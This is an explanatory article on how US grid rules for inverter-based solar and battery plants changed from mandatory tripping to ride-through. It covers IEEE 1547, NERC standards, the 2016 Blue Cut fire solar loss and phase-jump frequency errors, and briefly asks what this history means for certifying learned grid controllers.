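# How grid operators came to accept inverter-based controllers, and lessons for certifying learned ones

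## What is an inverter, and who decides whether its controls may connect to the grid?

An inverter is a power-electronic device that turns direct current into alternating current. Solar panels and batteries supply direct current and the grid runs on alternating current, so solar and battery plants need inverters to export their power. Modern wind turbines use similar converters. Engineers call a plant that connects to the grid through these devices an inverter-based resource (IBR). Software largely determines how an IBR responds in the moments after a disturbance. A manufacturer writes the code, and the plant's owner chooses or inherits the settings.

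Most coal, gas, nuclear and hydroelectric plants use synchronous generators, heavy rotating machines whose speed stays locked to the grid's frequency. The industry had decades of experience with these machines before inverters became common, and it based some of its rules on what the machines could tolerate.

### Supply, demand and the first tenth of a second

A grid's wires store almost no energy. The *Reliability Primer* (2024), a guide by the staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), compares each grid to one large machine in which customers consume electricity the instant generators produce it. North America has four such grids, covering the east, the west, Texas and Québec, with only a few small direct-current ties between them.

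Frequency shows whether supply and demand match. Alternating current in the United States completes 60 cycles a second, or 60 hertz (Hz), and all the synchronous generators on one grid turn in step with it. If a large power station fails, the remaining generators supply the missing power from the energy of their rotation, which engineers call inertia. This slows them down, and the frequency falls across the whole grid at once.

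The frequency falls at a rate equal to the normal frequency times the missing power, divided by twice the stored rotational energy. If a grid with 100 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy loses 1 gigawatt of supply, its frequency drops by 0.3 Hz each second. With no other response, it would reach 59.5 Hz, less than 1% below normal, in under two seconds. *Inertia and the Power Grid* (Denholm, Mai and colleagues, 2020) explains that automatic equipment in most of the United States starts to disconnect customers at that frequency, though the Texas threshold is 59.3 Hz.

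Voltage is more local. Engineers usually state it "per unit", as a fraction of its normal value, so 0.9 per unit is 90% of normal. A fault (a short circuit) lowers the voltage sharply nearby and less so farther away. Protective relays detect the fault, and circuit breakers disconnect the affected line. *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbance Analysis* (2018), by NERC, the corporation that writes binding reliability rules for the US grid, lists eleven faults in 2016 and 2017 that caused the grid to lose solar output. In the ten with a recorded time, breakers cleared the fault in 2.05 to 3.45 cycles, or 34 to 58 thousandths of a second.

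The voltage wave also shifts in time when a fault starts, because power suddenly flows along different paths, and again when the breakers open. Engineers call this shift a phase jump. It can happen without a change in the grid's frequency.

A fault normally disturbs voltage in one region for a few cycles, while the loss of a power station disturbs frequency across the whole grid for far longer. Much of what operators require of generators is meant to keep a fault from causing a loss of generation. In August 2016, a normally cleared fault in Southern California caused the loss of 1,178 MW of solar power.

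### Physics first, or code first

A synchronous generator first responds to a change on the grid without measuring it, because magnetic forces couple its rotor to the grid. The change immediately draws energy from the rotor or pushes energy into it. The governor, which adjusts the mechanical power driving the machine, takes more than half a second to act (Hoke, 2023, *High-Level Overview of Inverter-Based Resources (IBRs)*). During a fault, the machine delivers four to seven times its rated current, and many protection systems rely on that surge to detect the fault.

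An inverter does not supply such a surge, because its controls hold the current close to the rated value to protect its sensitive transistors. It also has little or no inertia of its own, but its controls can react in well under one cycle, faster than any governor. NERC's *An Introduction to Inverter-Based Resources on the Bulk Power System* (2023) attributes an inverter's behavior to software and power electronics, and a synchronous generator's to the physical properties of the machine.

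Synchronous plants also have relays and digital controls, and they also shut down in disturbances. NERC counts their sensitive auxiliary equipment as a weakness that inverter plants mostly lack. But an engineer can predict a rotor's first response to a disturbance from its mass and magnetic field, while predicting an inverter's requires knowing its code and settings.

### Inside a grid-following inverter

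FERC's *Reliability Standards for Frequency and Voltage Protection Settings and Ride-Through* (2025) notes that most installed inverter plants are grid-following, meaning they measure the grid's voltage and synchronise to it. A newer type, the grid-forming inverter, sets its own voltage. The control sequence starts with sensors that sample the voltage at the inverter's terminals many times per cycle.

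The software uses those samples to work out the phase angle, which is how far the voltage wave is through its cycle. It does this with a phase-locked loop, a feedback calculation that continually corrects an estimate of the angle. NERC's technical guideline *BPS-Connected Inverter-Based Resource Performance* (2018) describes the usual version. The software re-expresses the measured voltages in a frame that rotates with the estimated angle, where a steady wave becomes two constant numbers, V cos δ and V sin δ. V is the size of the voltage, and δ is the gap between the true angle and the estimate. A controller speeds up or slows down the estimate until V sin δ reaches zero, at which point the estimate matches the grid's angle.

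The loop also produces a frequency reading, which is the speed at which its angle estimate turns. This reading can cause trouble when the phase jumps. NERC shows a loop's response to a voltage dip to 0.5 per unit lasting about six cycles, with a phase jump of −60 degrees at the start and 170 degrees at the end. The loop finds the new angle within a couple of cycles, but to catch up it has to turn its estimate much slower or faster than the grid, so the frequency reading spikes even though the true frequency stays constant.

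A 60-degree lag is a sixth of a cycle, so a loop that absorbs it over two cycles counts only one and five-sixths cycles in that time. Its average reading is 55 Hz, even though the grid is running at exactly 60 Hz. NERC therefore recommends calculating frequency over a window, typically three to six cycles, before any protection acts on it. In 2018 there was no standard way to calculate frequency during a disturbance, and two inverters with identical frequency limits could react differently to the same fault.

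Once the software has the angle, it computes how much current to inject. Current in step with the voltage delivers power, while current a quarter-cycle out of step, called reactive current, delivers no net power but raises or lowers the local voltage. Hoke describes the controls as nested loops, in which power loops compare output with a target and inner current loops regulate the current the inverter produces. Because power is proportional to voltage times in-step current, an inverter at half the normal voltage would need twice its normal current to deliver full power. Its transistors cannot carry that much, so the code caps the current and the power falls.

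Protection limits can override all of this. NERC lists more than a dozen protective functions in an inverter, for conditions such as excess current, low voltage, abnormal frequency, loss of synchronism and high internal temperature. When one operates, the transistors stop switching within microseconds. Some limits protect the hardware, but others are closer to design choices. Many manufacturers told NERC that their inverters could run indefinitely at frequencies down to 57 Hz, so an inverter that shuts down at 59 Hz may be at no risk of damage.

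A plant controller coordinates the individual inverters, but it updates its commands at most about ten times a second, so a three-cycle fault ends before it can respond. When the voltage falls below the normal range, the controller stops updating them and each inverter follows its own code.

### One voltage dip, four terms

Suppose a 100 MW solar plant is running at full output when a fault on a line some distance away pulls its voltage down to 0.6 per unit. The voltage returns to normal after three cycles, or a twentieth of a second. At a second 100 MW plant, much farther from the fault, the voltage drops only to 0.93 per unit.

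| Term | Output during the dip | Output afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous operation (the distant plant) | About 100 MW, because 0.93 lies within the normal range of roughly 0.9 to 1.1 per unit | 100 MW |
| Ride-through, with current (the nearer plant) | Up to about 60 MW, if the inverters hold their current at its normal value | 100 MW almost at once |
| Momentary cessation (the nearer plant) | None, though the plant stays connected | A short delay, then a climb back to 100 MW, which NERC's 2018 advice would complete in about a second |
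| Trip (the nearer plant) | None | None for a set delay, often five minutes, and then a restart |

An inverter has tripped if it must wait before supplying power again, whether or not a breaker opened. IEEE 1547-2018, the main US standard for small generators, sets a default delay of 300 seconds, adjustable up to 600. NERC also found the five-minute timer in many large plants. In the imagined case, the plant stays offline 6,000 times as long as the fault lasted.

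Ride-through is the ambiguous term of the four. The IEEE definition requires a generator to withstand a disturbance and continue operating "as specified", and a specification may permit momentary cessation. A plant could therefore meet the definition while supplying nothing during a fault. NERC found inverters using momentary cessation in this way in 2017. The definition that FERC approved in 2025 requires a plant to remain connected and continue to operate, and the accompanying standard restricts momentary cessation.

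Losing one plant of this size barely changes the frequency of a large grid. The danger is that many inverters share a design and a setting, so one fault can take them all offline at once.

### Who makes the rules

In the United States, the rules for an inverter's controls depend on where the inverter connects, and no single body approves the controls. Rooftop solar and other small generators on the local distribution network are called distributed energy resources (DERs). Committees of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, write the technical rules for DERs as voluntary standards. One of these standards, IEEE 1547, becomes legally binding when a state utility commission adopts it for local connections. In February 2020, the board of the commissions' national association voted unanimously to recommend the 2018 edition, according to IEEE.

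Testing laboratories then certify inverter models against a companion standard, UL 1741. They use a type test, which applies the result for a sample unit to every unit of that model. This process takes years. IEEE published the revised 1547 in April 2018 and its test procedures in 2020, and the definitive edition of UL 1741 followed in September 2021. IEEE warned that requiring compliant inverters before April 2023 could keep equipment without the new certificate off the grid.

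Large solar plants often carry the same certificate because the National Electrical Code requires it and most solar developers do not qualify for the exemption that utilities generally have. NERC concluded that tests designed for local networks were not forcing the wrong behaviour on large plants, since an owner can select a different settings profile after certification. That conclusion depends on somebody configuring the inverter for its site.

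Federal authority covers the bulk power system, meaning the interconnected high-voltage network and the large plants that feed it. A 2005 law gave FERC oversight of the system's reliability and expressly excluded local distribution. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an independent non-profit, drafts the Reliability Standards with the industry, and FERC can approve them or direct changes. Approved standards bind the system's owners, operators and users. Six regional bodies audit compliance. According to FERC's *ERO Enterprise Map by region*, a violation passes from the regional body to NERC, which may impose a penalty, and then to FERC for final review.

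NERC also has weaker tools, including voluntary guidelines and alerts. NERC's *About Alerts* defines three levels of alert. A Level 1 advisory is for information only. A Level 2 recommendation proposes specific actions, and recipients must reply. Recipients must also reply to a Level 3 essential action, which NERC's board must approve before NERC issues it. NERC first used Level 3 for an alert on cold-weather preparation.

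The grid operator, meaning here the utilities and regional organisations that plan and run the network, decides whether a particular large plant may connect. Before the plant connects, the operator studies its likely effects using simulation models supplied by the owner, and the two agree on control settings. IEEE also has a standard for these plants, IEEE 2800, which is voluntary unless an operator or regulator adopts it. Laboratories test how a sample unit behaves and grid operators study how a model behaves, and neither step depends on an outsider reading the control code.

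Other countries divide the work differently. The European Union sets connection rules in network codes that ENTSO-E, the association of transmission operators, helps draft. Great Britain's National Energy System Operator maintains a Grid Code under the regulator Ofgem. The Australian Energy Market Operator assesses large connections under national rules.

All these arrangements were developed for controls that engineers wrote by hand. A learned controller gets its mapping from measurements to actions by fitting data or by trial and error in simulation. It might run a single battery or advise on switching across a whole network, and its designers may be unable to explain a given action. What evidence should a grid operator require before such a controller acts on the grid, and how far can experience with inverters guide that decision?

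## Why were small generators first told to switch off during disturbances?

IEEE 1547 began as a short rule for a small number of machines. A working group formed in the late 1990s, and IEEE published the 16-page first edition in 2003. The National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) study *Simulating Distributed Energy Resource Responses to Transmission System-Level Faults* (Kenyon and Mather, 2020) notes that most small generators at the time were emergency diesel sets or combined heat and power plants. Solar panels were expensive and rare. NREL's *Study Sheds Light on New IEEE Standard 1547-2018 Categories* (2020) puts solar capacity in 2003 at less than 1% of the 2020 level.

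The drafters therefore considered only the local network. If the voltage or frequency left its normal range, a small generator had to disconnect so that the utility's equipment could work as if the generator did not exist.

### The case for tripping

A local distribution line traditionally carried power one way, from a substation out to customers, so opening one breaker was enough to cut off a fault. A generator farther along the line can keep feeding the fault after the breaker opens. According to Walling's 2017 article for US electric cooperatives, *Revision of IEEE Standard 1547*, the standard's 2003 edition required a generator to switch off for any fault on its own circuit.

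An open breaker can also leave the generator supplying nearby houses by itself, on a live stretch of line that engineers call an unintentional island. This endangers repair crews, who may assume the line is dead. Reconnecting the island to the grid can also damage equipment. Many breakers close again automatically after a short pause, in case the fault has cleared, and by then the island's voltage wave may have drifted out of step with the grid's. The 2003 edition required generators to stop supplying an island within two seconds and before the breaker reclosed.

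Narrow limits on voltage and frequency were a simple way to make small generators switch off when their line was isolated from the grid. Generation on an isolated line rarely matches consumption exactly, so the voltage or frequency soon drifts, and an inverter with narrow limits shuts down before it drifts far. Walling says the sensitive voltage limits let manufacturers meet the fault and island requirements with "rather crude and unselective approaches".

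A generator had to stop within 0.16 seconds, or about ten cycles, if voltage fell below 0.5 per unit, and within two seconds if it was between 0.5 and 0.88 per unit. SMA's *Technical Data* (2014), from an inverter manual, lists the IEEE 1547 default shutdown time as 0.16 seconds for frequencies above 60.5 Hz or below 57 Hz. Between 57 and 59.3 Hz, the default was 10 seconds, adjustable from 0.16 to 300 seconds.

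The standard's trip times were maximums, so an inverter that shut down at the slightest disturbance still complied. In Walling's example, a generator at 85% voltage had to trip within two seconds, but it was allowed to trip in one cycle.

### The same setting on 200,000 roofs

Suppose the imaginary grid from the previous section, with 100 gigawatt-seconds of stored rotational energy, also has 200,000 rooftop solar systems. Each produces 5 kW, so together they supply 1 GW, and all of them trip as soon as the frequency falls to 59.3 Hz.

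A 1 GW power station fails and the frequency starts to fall. The governors on the remaining power stations respond, and they have replaced the missing gigawatt just as the frequency reaches 59.3 Hz, which should stop the fall. If a single rooftop system tripped at this point, the frequency would resume falling at 1.5 millionths of a hertz per second, too slowly to notice. But all 200,000 systems measure the same frequency and are set to trip at 59.3 Hz, so the grid loses another gigawatt. With the reserves already used, the frequency falls at 0.3 Hz per second. If this grid starts disconnecting customers at 59.0 Hz, the disconnections begin one second later.

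This is a common-cause failure, in which many devices fail together because they share a design, a setting or a software version. Each system behaves as certified. If the same systems had thresholds spread evenly from 59.3 Hz down to 57.3 Hz, a dip to 59.2 Hz would disconnect only about 50 MW.

Walling points out that the 2003 threshold was above the level at which some regions start disconnecting customers. Small generators there would disconnect during a dip from which the grid could otherwise have recovered. It makes no difference whether the generators are in one town or spread over a dozen states.

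Germany found the same flaw at high frequency. Its original connection rules required small generators to trip at 50.2 Hz, just 0.2 Hz above the normal European frequency. After owners had installed a large amount of capacity, engineers realised that a modest rise in frequency, for instance after a sudden loss of demand, would trip so much generation at once that the frequency would then fall to a dangerously low level. Walling describes the remedy as a large, complicated and expensive retrofit of hundreds of thousands of existing units.

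High frequency means that a grid has too much generation, so it helps if some generators reduce their output. The German rule removed all of them at one threshold. A gradual reduction, which engineers call frequency droop, avoids the cliff, and the 2018 edition of IEEE 1547 requires it. By default, an inverter ignores the first 0.036 Hz of deviation and then cuts its output in proportion, at a rate that would take it from full power to zero over another 3 Hz. At 60.5 Hz it gives up about 15% of its rated power. SMA's older default would have removed 100% within 0.16 seconds. (Two months after publication, IEEE had to issue a correction for a sign error in the droop formula.)

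Low voltage can cause the same kind of mass trip across the region around a fault. Electric motors, especially those in air conditioners, may stall during the dip and draw a heavy reactive current, which keeps local voltage low long after breakers have cleared the fault. An inverter that could survive a three-cycle dip may therefore be exposed to one lasting many seconds.

Tripping can even harm the local line that the rule was written to protect. Walling describes a landfill-gas generator near the far end of a line, where its output raises the voltage. The utility's voltage regulators adjust to its presence. If a fault on a neighbouring line makes the generator trip, the regulators are in the wrong position, and customers get low voltage until they readjust.

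Most older units also restart at nearly the same moment, once their delay of up to five minutes ends, according to NERC's *Bulk Power System Reliability Perspectives on the Adoption of IEEE 1547-2018* (2023). After a blackout, when operators are balancing a small amount of generation against a small amount of demand, the sudden jump in generation can upset that balance. The 2018 edition of IEEE 1547 requires inverters to be capable of ramping up gradually, over five minutes by default, and lets small units use a random delay instead.

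### From "shall trip" to "shall ride through"

IEEE reversed the rule in two steps. In May 2014 it approved the first, an amendment to three clauses of the 2003 text (IEEE, 2014). The amendment allowed small generators to help regulate voltage and to ride through abnormal voltage, and it let their operators agree on different trip settings with the utility (IEEE, 2017). Default frequency limits also loosened. Tesla lists IEEE 1547 defaults, apparently from the amended edition, that let generators stay connected for two seconds above 60.5 Hz.

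The amendment did not require generators to ride through disturbances. *Revising IEEE Std. 1547 and 1547.1 to Maintain Power System Reliability* (Boemer, Huque and colleagues, 2016) calls the amendment "relatively late" and says the full revision, which also began in 2014, was meant to add that requirement.

FERC moved faster on the connections it controls. In July 2016, its Order No. 828 required new generators of up to 20 MW that connected under FERC's standard small-generator agreement to ride through abnormal voltage and frequency, as FERC already required of larger plants. The order did not cover most rooftop systems, because states govern their connections.

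The second step came in 2018, when a new edition of IEEE Standard 1547 required generators to ride through disturbances. *Highlights of IEEE Standard 1547-2018* (Narang and Ingram, 2019) traces the wording from "shall trip" in 2003 to "may ride through" in 2014 and "shall ride through" in 2018. Narang chaired the working group, which had more than 120 members and took four years. The new edition passed its ballot with 93% approval, above the required 75%.

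Much of the added length comes from accommodating engines. IEEE 1547 applies to every kind of small generator, and an engine driving a synchronous machine cannot survive deep voltage dips as easily as an inverter can. A single strict rule might have shut out generators that burn landfill methane, even though regulators may want them for other reasons. The 2018 edition therefore defines three performance categories and lets whoever governs the connection, usually a state utility commission, choose among them.

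- Category I is the least demanding. The working group based it on a German code for synchronous generators, and every common technology can meet it.
- Category II follows NERC's protection rule for large plants, with extra time at low voltage to allow for stalled motors.
- Category III is for places with very high levels of distributed generation. It draws on rules in California and Hawaii, and Walling says the Californian utilities asked for it.

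The table compares the default limits. NERC gives the 2018 trip limits, and the minimum ride-through times at 0.8 and 0.6 per unit follow from the curves that Kenyon and Mather programmed into their simulation. The 2003 frequency figures are SMA's defaults.

| Condition | 2003 | 2018, Category I | 2018, Category II | 2018, Category III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep voltage dip, latest trip | Below 0.50 per unit: 0.16 s | Below 0.45: 0.16 s | Below 0.45: 0.16 s | Below 0.50: 2 s |
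| Shallower dip, latest trip | Below 0.88: 2 s | Below 0.70: 2 s | Below 0.70: 10 s | Below 0.88: 21 s |
| Minimum time connected at 0.8 per unit | None | 1.1 s | 4.3 s | 20 s |
| Minimum time connected at 0.6 per unit | None | 0.16 s | 0.32 s | 10 s |
| Low frequency, latest trip | Below 59.3 Hz: 10 s; below 57 Hz: 0.16 s | Below 58.5 Hz: 300 s; below 56.5 Hz: 0.16 s | Same as I | Same as I |
| High frequency, latest trip | Above 60.5 Hz: 0.16 s | Above 61.2 Hz: 300 s; above 62 Hz: 0.16 s | Same as I | Same as I |
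| Rate of frequency change to ride through | None | 0.5 Hz per second | 2 Hz per second | 3 Hz per second |

In the previous section's three-cycle dip to 0.6 per unit, a rooftop inverter built to the 2003 edition could trip and stay off for five minutes. An inverter in any of the 2018 categories must stay connected, though in Categories I and II it may stop injecting current at that voltage. Category III inverters must keep supplying current at 0.6 per unit and use momentary cessation only below 0.5. After most dips, an inverter must restore at least 80% of its earlier current within 0.4 seconds of the voltage's return.

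The 2018 edition also covers phase jumps. Three-phase units must ride through a 20-degree shift in the phase of the overall voltage, and single-phase units must ride through a 60-degree shift. NERC mentions a British disturbance in August 2019, when about 150 MW of small generators tripped because their protection reacted to shifts of more than six degrees. Ordinary faults on the high-voltage network often cause shifts that large.

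### How can an inverter tell an island from a distant fault?

Ride-through makes islands harder to detect. A voltage of 0.8 per unit might come from a fault 200 miles away, in which case the inverter should stay on, or from a breaker that has just isolated the street. Wider limits leave more islands inside the permitted range. High-voltage network operators wanted long trip times, but local utilities wanted short ones because they worried about their line crews and protection schemes.

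The working group kept both duties and left manufacturers to reconcile them. An inverter must still detect an island and trip within two seconds. It must also ride through disturbances, and under the text, falsely detecting an island does not excuse a failure to do so. Inverters therefore cannot simply treat any abnormal voltage as a sign of an island. They can instead use active methods, such as nudging the frequency slightly and measuring the response. The frequency drifts in a small island but barely changes on a large grid. The laboratory test for island detection uses the widest permitted trip settings, with the grid-support functions switched on.

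The evidence for this settlement is good but incomplete. NERC reports tests at Sandia National Laboratories in which islands lasted roughly three times as long when the inverters' grid-support functions were on, but none lasted more than two seconds. Further work at Sandia found that inverters could fail to detect an island when others on the same line used different detection methods, or when synchronous machines were present. Islands containing certain motors can also last more than two seconds, whether or not the support functions are on. Few people have tested many inverters together on a real line. The standard allows a utility and a generator's operator to agree to extend the two-second limit to five, but many utilities consider that unsuitable.

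A second compromise followed in 2020. Category III had originally forbidden utilities from setting trip times shorter than 21 seconds for shallow dips or 2 seconds for deep ones, which many protection engineers thought too long. IEEE then amended the standard to allow settings as short as 2 seconds for shallow dips and 0.16 seconds for deep ones.

The trip settings override the ride-through requirement, so a utility can now buy Category III inverters and set them to exactly the voltage limits of 2003. The rules would still be stricter than before, because an inverter must now stay connected until shortly before its set trip time. But the hardware's ability to survive a 20-second voltage dip does not help the grid if the inverter is set to trip after two seconds.

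### What would the new rules have saved?

Kenyon and Mather compared the two editions on a model of the western North American grid with about 9 GW of distributed solar. They used a planning case set near noon on a hot summer day in 2023, when solar output and air-conditioning demand are both high.

Researchers first simulated 400 faults on major transmission routes and scored each by how far and how long it depressed the voltage at places with distributed solar. They then chose three of these faults, one each in Colorado, Arizona and Southern California. Each was a three-phase short circuit that breakers cleared after six cycles, taking the line out of service.

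A transmission model lumps all the small generators at a substation together, so it cannot show one inverter tripping while its neighbour stays on. To capture this, the researchers took the voltage at each affected substation, in steps of a quarter of a cycle over 30 seconds, and fed it into a separate model of a local network with 50 inverters. Each inverter responded to its own voltage and had its own timers. For Southern California, they modelled 123 local networks with 6,150 inverters in total. They then fed the combined output back into the transmission model to see how the wider grid would respond.

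| Fault | Distributed solar at affected substations | Peak loss, 2003 rules | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | 135 MW | 130 MW | 100 MW | 100 MW | 80 MW |
| Arizona | 1,400 MW | 1,390 MW | 1,330 MW | 1,330 MW | 1,330 MW |
| Southern California | 4,200 MW | 4,000 MW | 2,550 MW | 2,340 MW | 1,500 MW |

In Southern California, the grid lost about 95% of the affected solar power under the 2003 rules and a little over a third under Category III. The largest sudden loss that western planners normally prepared for was 2,740 MW, from two units at the Palo Verde nuclear plant. The loss under the 2003 rules was larger than that, and the losses under all three new categories were smaller.

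The Arizona simulation shows the limits of ride-through. So many air conditioners stalled that the voltage stayed low for more than 30 seconds, longer than any ride-through category covers. Category III still delayed part of the loss, nearly half of which came about ten seconds into the simulation rather than at the moment of the fault.

The 2003 column shows a worst case, in which every inverter trips the instant its voltage falls below 0.88 per unit. The standard permitted this but did not require it, so the researchers also tried an optimistic version in which inverters used their full two seconds. On one Californian network, these inverters did about as well as Category III. On another, where the voltage recovered more slowly, they all tripped after two seconds, while every Category III inverter stayed on. The researchers also interpreted the 2018 rules pessimistically. Mather explains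 in *DER's Impact on Bulk System Reliability* that the model assumed zero current wherever the standard did not explicitly require some.

The grid model was also fairly old and left out the automatic schemes that western operators use to contain such events. Kenyon and Mather say their results are useful mainly for comparing one set of rules with another and do not identify an existing reliability problem. The ranking of the categories is probably more trustworthy than any single megawatt figure.

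### Who adopted the new rules

California's Rule 21, which governs connections to the local networks of the state's large utilities, already went further than the 2014 amendment. From September 2017, it required new distributed solar systems to use "smart inverters" with many of the functions that IEEE later made standard. Californians have since installed thousands of megawatts of these inverters. But the rule applied to new equipment, and NERC expects much of the older equipment, which may still trip in a disturbance, to remain for decades.

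UL, the body behind the certification standard UL 1741, added a supplement to it for inverters built to rules like California's and later added another for the 2018 edition of IEEE 1547. Manufacturers can use whichever one their market requires. Narang and Ingram cite a UL estimate that certifying a single model under the earlier supplement produces more than 700 test files.

Elsewhere uptake has been slow and uneven. In March 2023, five years after IEEE published the revision, NERC was still urging state regulators to begin proceedings, and it expected each to need about two years to agree on categories and settings. It advised them to avoid Category I for inverters. Some utilities wanted as little change as possible. The *Guide to the IEEE 1547-2018* from NRECA, the national association of rural electric cooperatives, includes "business as usual" settings that make a new device behave as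 much as possible like one built to the 2003 edition.

Even where a regulator has chosen good settings, whether a particular inverter rides through a fault depends on the installer entering them. Many manufacturers preload profiles, so the installer only has to pick "California" or "Hawaii" from a menu. According to NERC, no third party validates these profiles, and utilities often check the settings only by looking at the installer's photograph of the inverter's screen.

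The next revision may address part of this. Early ideas for its scope included a common file format for settings, cybersecurity, and the role of companies that control many small generators together (IEEE, 2021). IEEE's page on the standard still lists the 2018 edition and no successor.

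## What went wrong in the Blue Cut fire of 2016?

IEEE wrote its 2003 rule for small generators on local lines, but many manufacturers also used it as the default for inverters in large solar plants on the high-voltage network. Some of the resulting problems became clear on 16 August 2016, during a brush fire in Southern California.

The Blue Cut fire started at 10:36 a.m. in the Cajon Pass and spread quickly toward a corridor of five major transmission lines. By the end of the day it had caused 15 faults, 13 on Southern California Edison's lines and two on the Los Angeles city utility's. Circuit breakers cleared all 15 normally. The fullest account is NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017), written by a joint task force with WECC, which oversees reliability on the western grid. Inverter manufacturers and plant owners also took part.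 The task force found that four of the faults led to a loss of solar power.

| Time | Type of fault | Time to clear | Solar output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:45 | Between two phases | 2.49 cycles | 1,178 MW |
| 14:04 | One phase to ground | 2.93 cycles | 234 MW |
| 15:13 | One phase to ground | 3.45 cycles | 311 MW |
| 15:19 | One phase to ground | 3.05 cycles | 30 MW |

These faults left the solar plants' grid connections live, but the plants' inverters stopped supplying power in response to the disturbance. Southern California Edison looked for a similar loss among small generators on its local networks and found no noticeable one.

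The western grid's frequency fell to 59.867 Hz and took about seven minutes to recover. It stayed well above the 59.5 Hz threshold for disconnecting customers, and the loss of generation was less than half of the 2,740 MW that western planners normally prepared for. But solar power was growing fast in California. On days of light demand, large solar plants had already met 47% of the load in the area run by the state's grid operator.

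About two thirds of the lost output came back within five minutes. Three plants totaling 400 MW stayed offline until the next day, reportedly because the grid operator had ordered them to. If they had come back sooner, the afternoon's losses might have been larger.

The 11:45 loss had three causes. About 700 MW of inverters tripped because they measured a frequency below 57 Hz, though the grid's actual frequency never came near that. About 450 MW went into momentary cessation because the voltage was low. Another 100 MW or so had started momentary cessation when protection against excess current on the solar-panel side tripped the inverters. Ten months later, the manufacturers still could not explain these last trips. (The estimates are rounded, so they add up to slightly more than 1,178 MW.)

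### How a jump in angle becomes a fall in frequency

An inverter calculates frequency from how fast the angle of the local voltage wave advances, so a phase jump distorts the reading. Suppose a fault sets the wave back by 20 degrees, or one eighteenth of a cycle. An inverter that measures over one normal cycle, a sixtieth of a second, counts only seventeen eighteenths of a cycle. It calculates a frequency of 56.7 Hz, while every synchronous generator on the grid is still turning at 60 Hz.

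Roscoe, Dyśko and colleagues (2017), in *The Case for Redefinition of Frequency and ROCOF*, give the general formula. With the jump in degrees and the measuring window in seconds, it comes to:

false change in frequency (Hz) = jump ÷ (360 × window)

A shorter window makes the error larger. As the window shrinks toward zero, the frequency calculated from an instantaneous jump grows without limit. The table applies the formula to windows of one, three and six cycles.

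| Measuring window | Frequency reading after a 20-degree setback | Setback needed for a reading of 57 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cycle | 56.7 Hz | 18 degrees |
| 3 cycles | 58.9 Hz | 54 degrees |
| 6 cycles | 59.4 Hz | 108 degrees |

The 20 degrees used here is illustrative and was not measured in the Cajon Pass, but it is realistic. During a storm over south-east England in January 2017, instruments on the high-voltage network recorded jumps of up to 20 degrees as faults started and cleared. Their frequency readings, taken over two to three cycles, were off by about −1 Hz and +0.7 Hz, although the underlying frequency had not changed. The formula gives an error of roughly 0.9 to 1.4 Hz for a 20-degree jump over such windows.

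The 11:45 fault was bad in this respect because it was a short circuit between two phases, which pulls their voltages toward each other and shifts both waves. The effect weakens with distance, but the region's solar plants are electrically close together, so many of them were exposed to the same distorted wave.

The inverters that tripped on frequency were set to shut down after 10 milliseconds below 57 Hz, less than two thirds of a cycle. The breakers needed about 42 milliseconds to clear the fault, so an inverter could measure a false frequency and shut down before the fault cleared. Allen Schriver of the North American Generator Forum, which represents plant owners, draws the same conclusion from fault recordings in ESIG's *The Bluecut Fire and the Inadvertent Loss of 1200 MW*.

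The evidence for this mechanism is strong because manufacturers reproduced it. Fault recorders at nearby substations had recorded the voltage waveform, and the manufacturers played it back into their inverters. In one model, the phase-locked loop produced a frequency close to the 57 Hz threshold. NERC had collected data from 26 solar developments with inverters from ten manufacturers, and it found the false-frequency trips in only one manufacturer's equipment. The trips therefore required a particular way of measuring frequency, combined with almost no delay before tripping, in addition to the fault itself.

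A simple plausibility check might have caught the error. A fall of 3.3 Hz in one cycle is 200 Hz per second, whereas Roscoe and colleagues put the normal range on large networks below 0.2 Hz per second. Frequency relays for synchronous generators typically use another safeguard, switching themselves off when the voltage drops below a cut-off, which can be as high as 80% of normal, because a frequency measured during a deep dip is unreliable. NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Performance Guideline* (2018) suggests the same approach for inverters. It also notes that the performance standards NERC used did not include a test for phase jumps, so an inverter could meet them all and still have this flaw.

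Britain had a related failure in May 2016, three months before the fire. A fault on a 400 kV line in the south-west, probably caused by lightning, shifted the phase by only five or six degrees at the nearest instrument. The network operator estimated that 400 MW of small solar generators tripped. Their relays treated a sudden phase shift as a sign that the generator had been cut off from the main grid, and many had a threshold of six degrees. Roscoe and colleagues point out that those relays worked as designed. Unlike the Californian inverters, which made a false measurement, the relays correctly measured a real shift, but the shift did not mean that the generators had been cut off.

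The fix in California was quick and inexpensive. The manufacturer and the grid operator agreed to have the inverters wait five seconds before tripping on low frequency and two seconds on high frequency, and restart after 150 seconds instead of 300. The false reading lasts only a few cycles, so it ends long before a five-second timer runs out.

### A "may" that manufacturers took for a "must"

Why would anyone set an inverter to trip in 10 milliseconds at 57 Hz? The manufacturer believed that a federal rule required it.

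The rule was PRC-024-2, a Reliability Standard on protection settings that took effect in mid-2016. Its text appears in WECC's *Generator Frequency and Voltage Protective Relay Settings*. The standard defines a "no trip zone" of frequencies and durations, and owners must set their protection so that it does not trip a generator inside that zone. A table gives the boundary. These are the low-frequency entries for the western grid:

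| Frequency | Entry in the table | What the owner had to ensure |
|---|---|---|
| Above 59.4 Hz | Continuous operation | No trip on frequency |
| 59.4 Hz or below | 180 seconds | No trip within that time |
| 58.4 Hz or below | 30 seconds | No trip within that time |
| 57.8 Hz or below | 7.5 seconds | No trip within that time |
| 57.3 Hz or below | 0.75 seconds | No trip within that time |
| 57.0 Hz or below | Instantaneous trip | Nothing |

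At 57 Hz a generator leaves the no-trip zone, and its owner may either let it trip at once or keep it running. According to a footnote in the standard, owners need not have frequency or voltage protection at all, so an inverter with no frequency trip would have complied.

But anyone who went straight to the table would find the words "Instantaneous trip", which look like an instruction. Many manufacturers took them as one, according to NERC. They also had a precedent in the 2003 edition of IEEE 1547, which really did require a trip below 57 Hz, by default within 0.16 seconds. The two documents used the same number for opposite purposes. (Even the IEEE default allowed sixteen times as long as the 10 milliseconds in the Californian inverters, and a delay of 0.16 seconds would have outlasted the fault and probably the false reading too.)

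Manufacturers treated the voltage limits the same way. In *Momentary Cessation*, a study for Sandia National Laboratories, Guttromson and Behnke (2020) describe inverters whose default voltage trips matched the edge of the no-trip zone instead of the hardware's limits. They call this a "fundamental misapplication" of the standard, because the standard never required a trip outside the zone and its voltages applied on the high-voltage side of the plant's transformer, not at the inverter's terminals.

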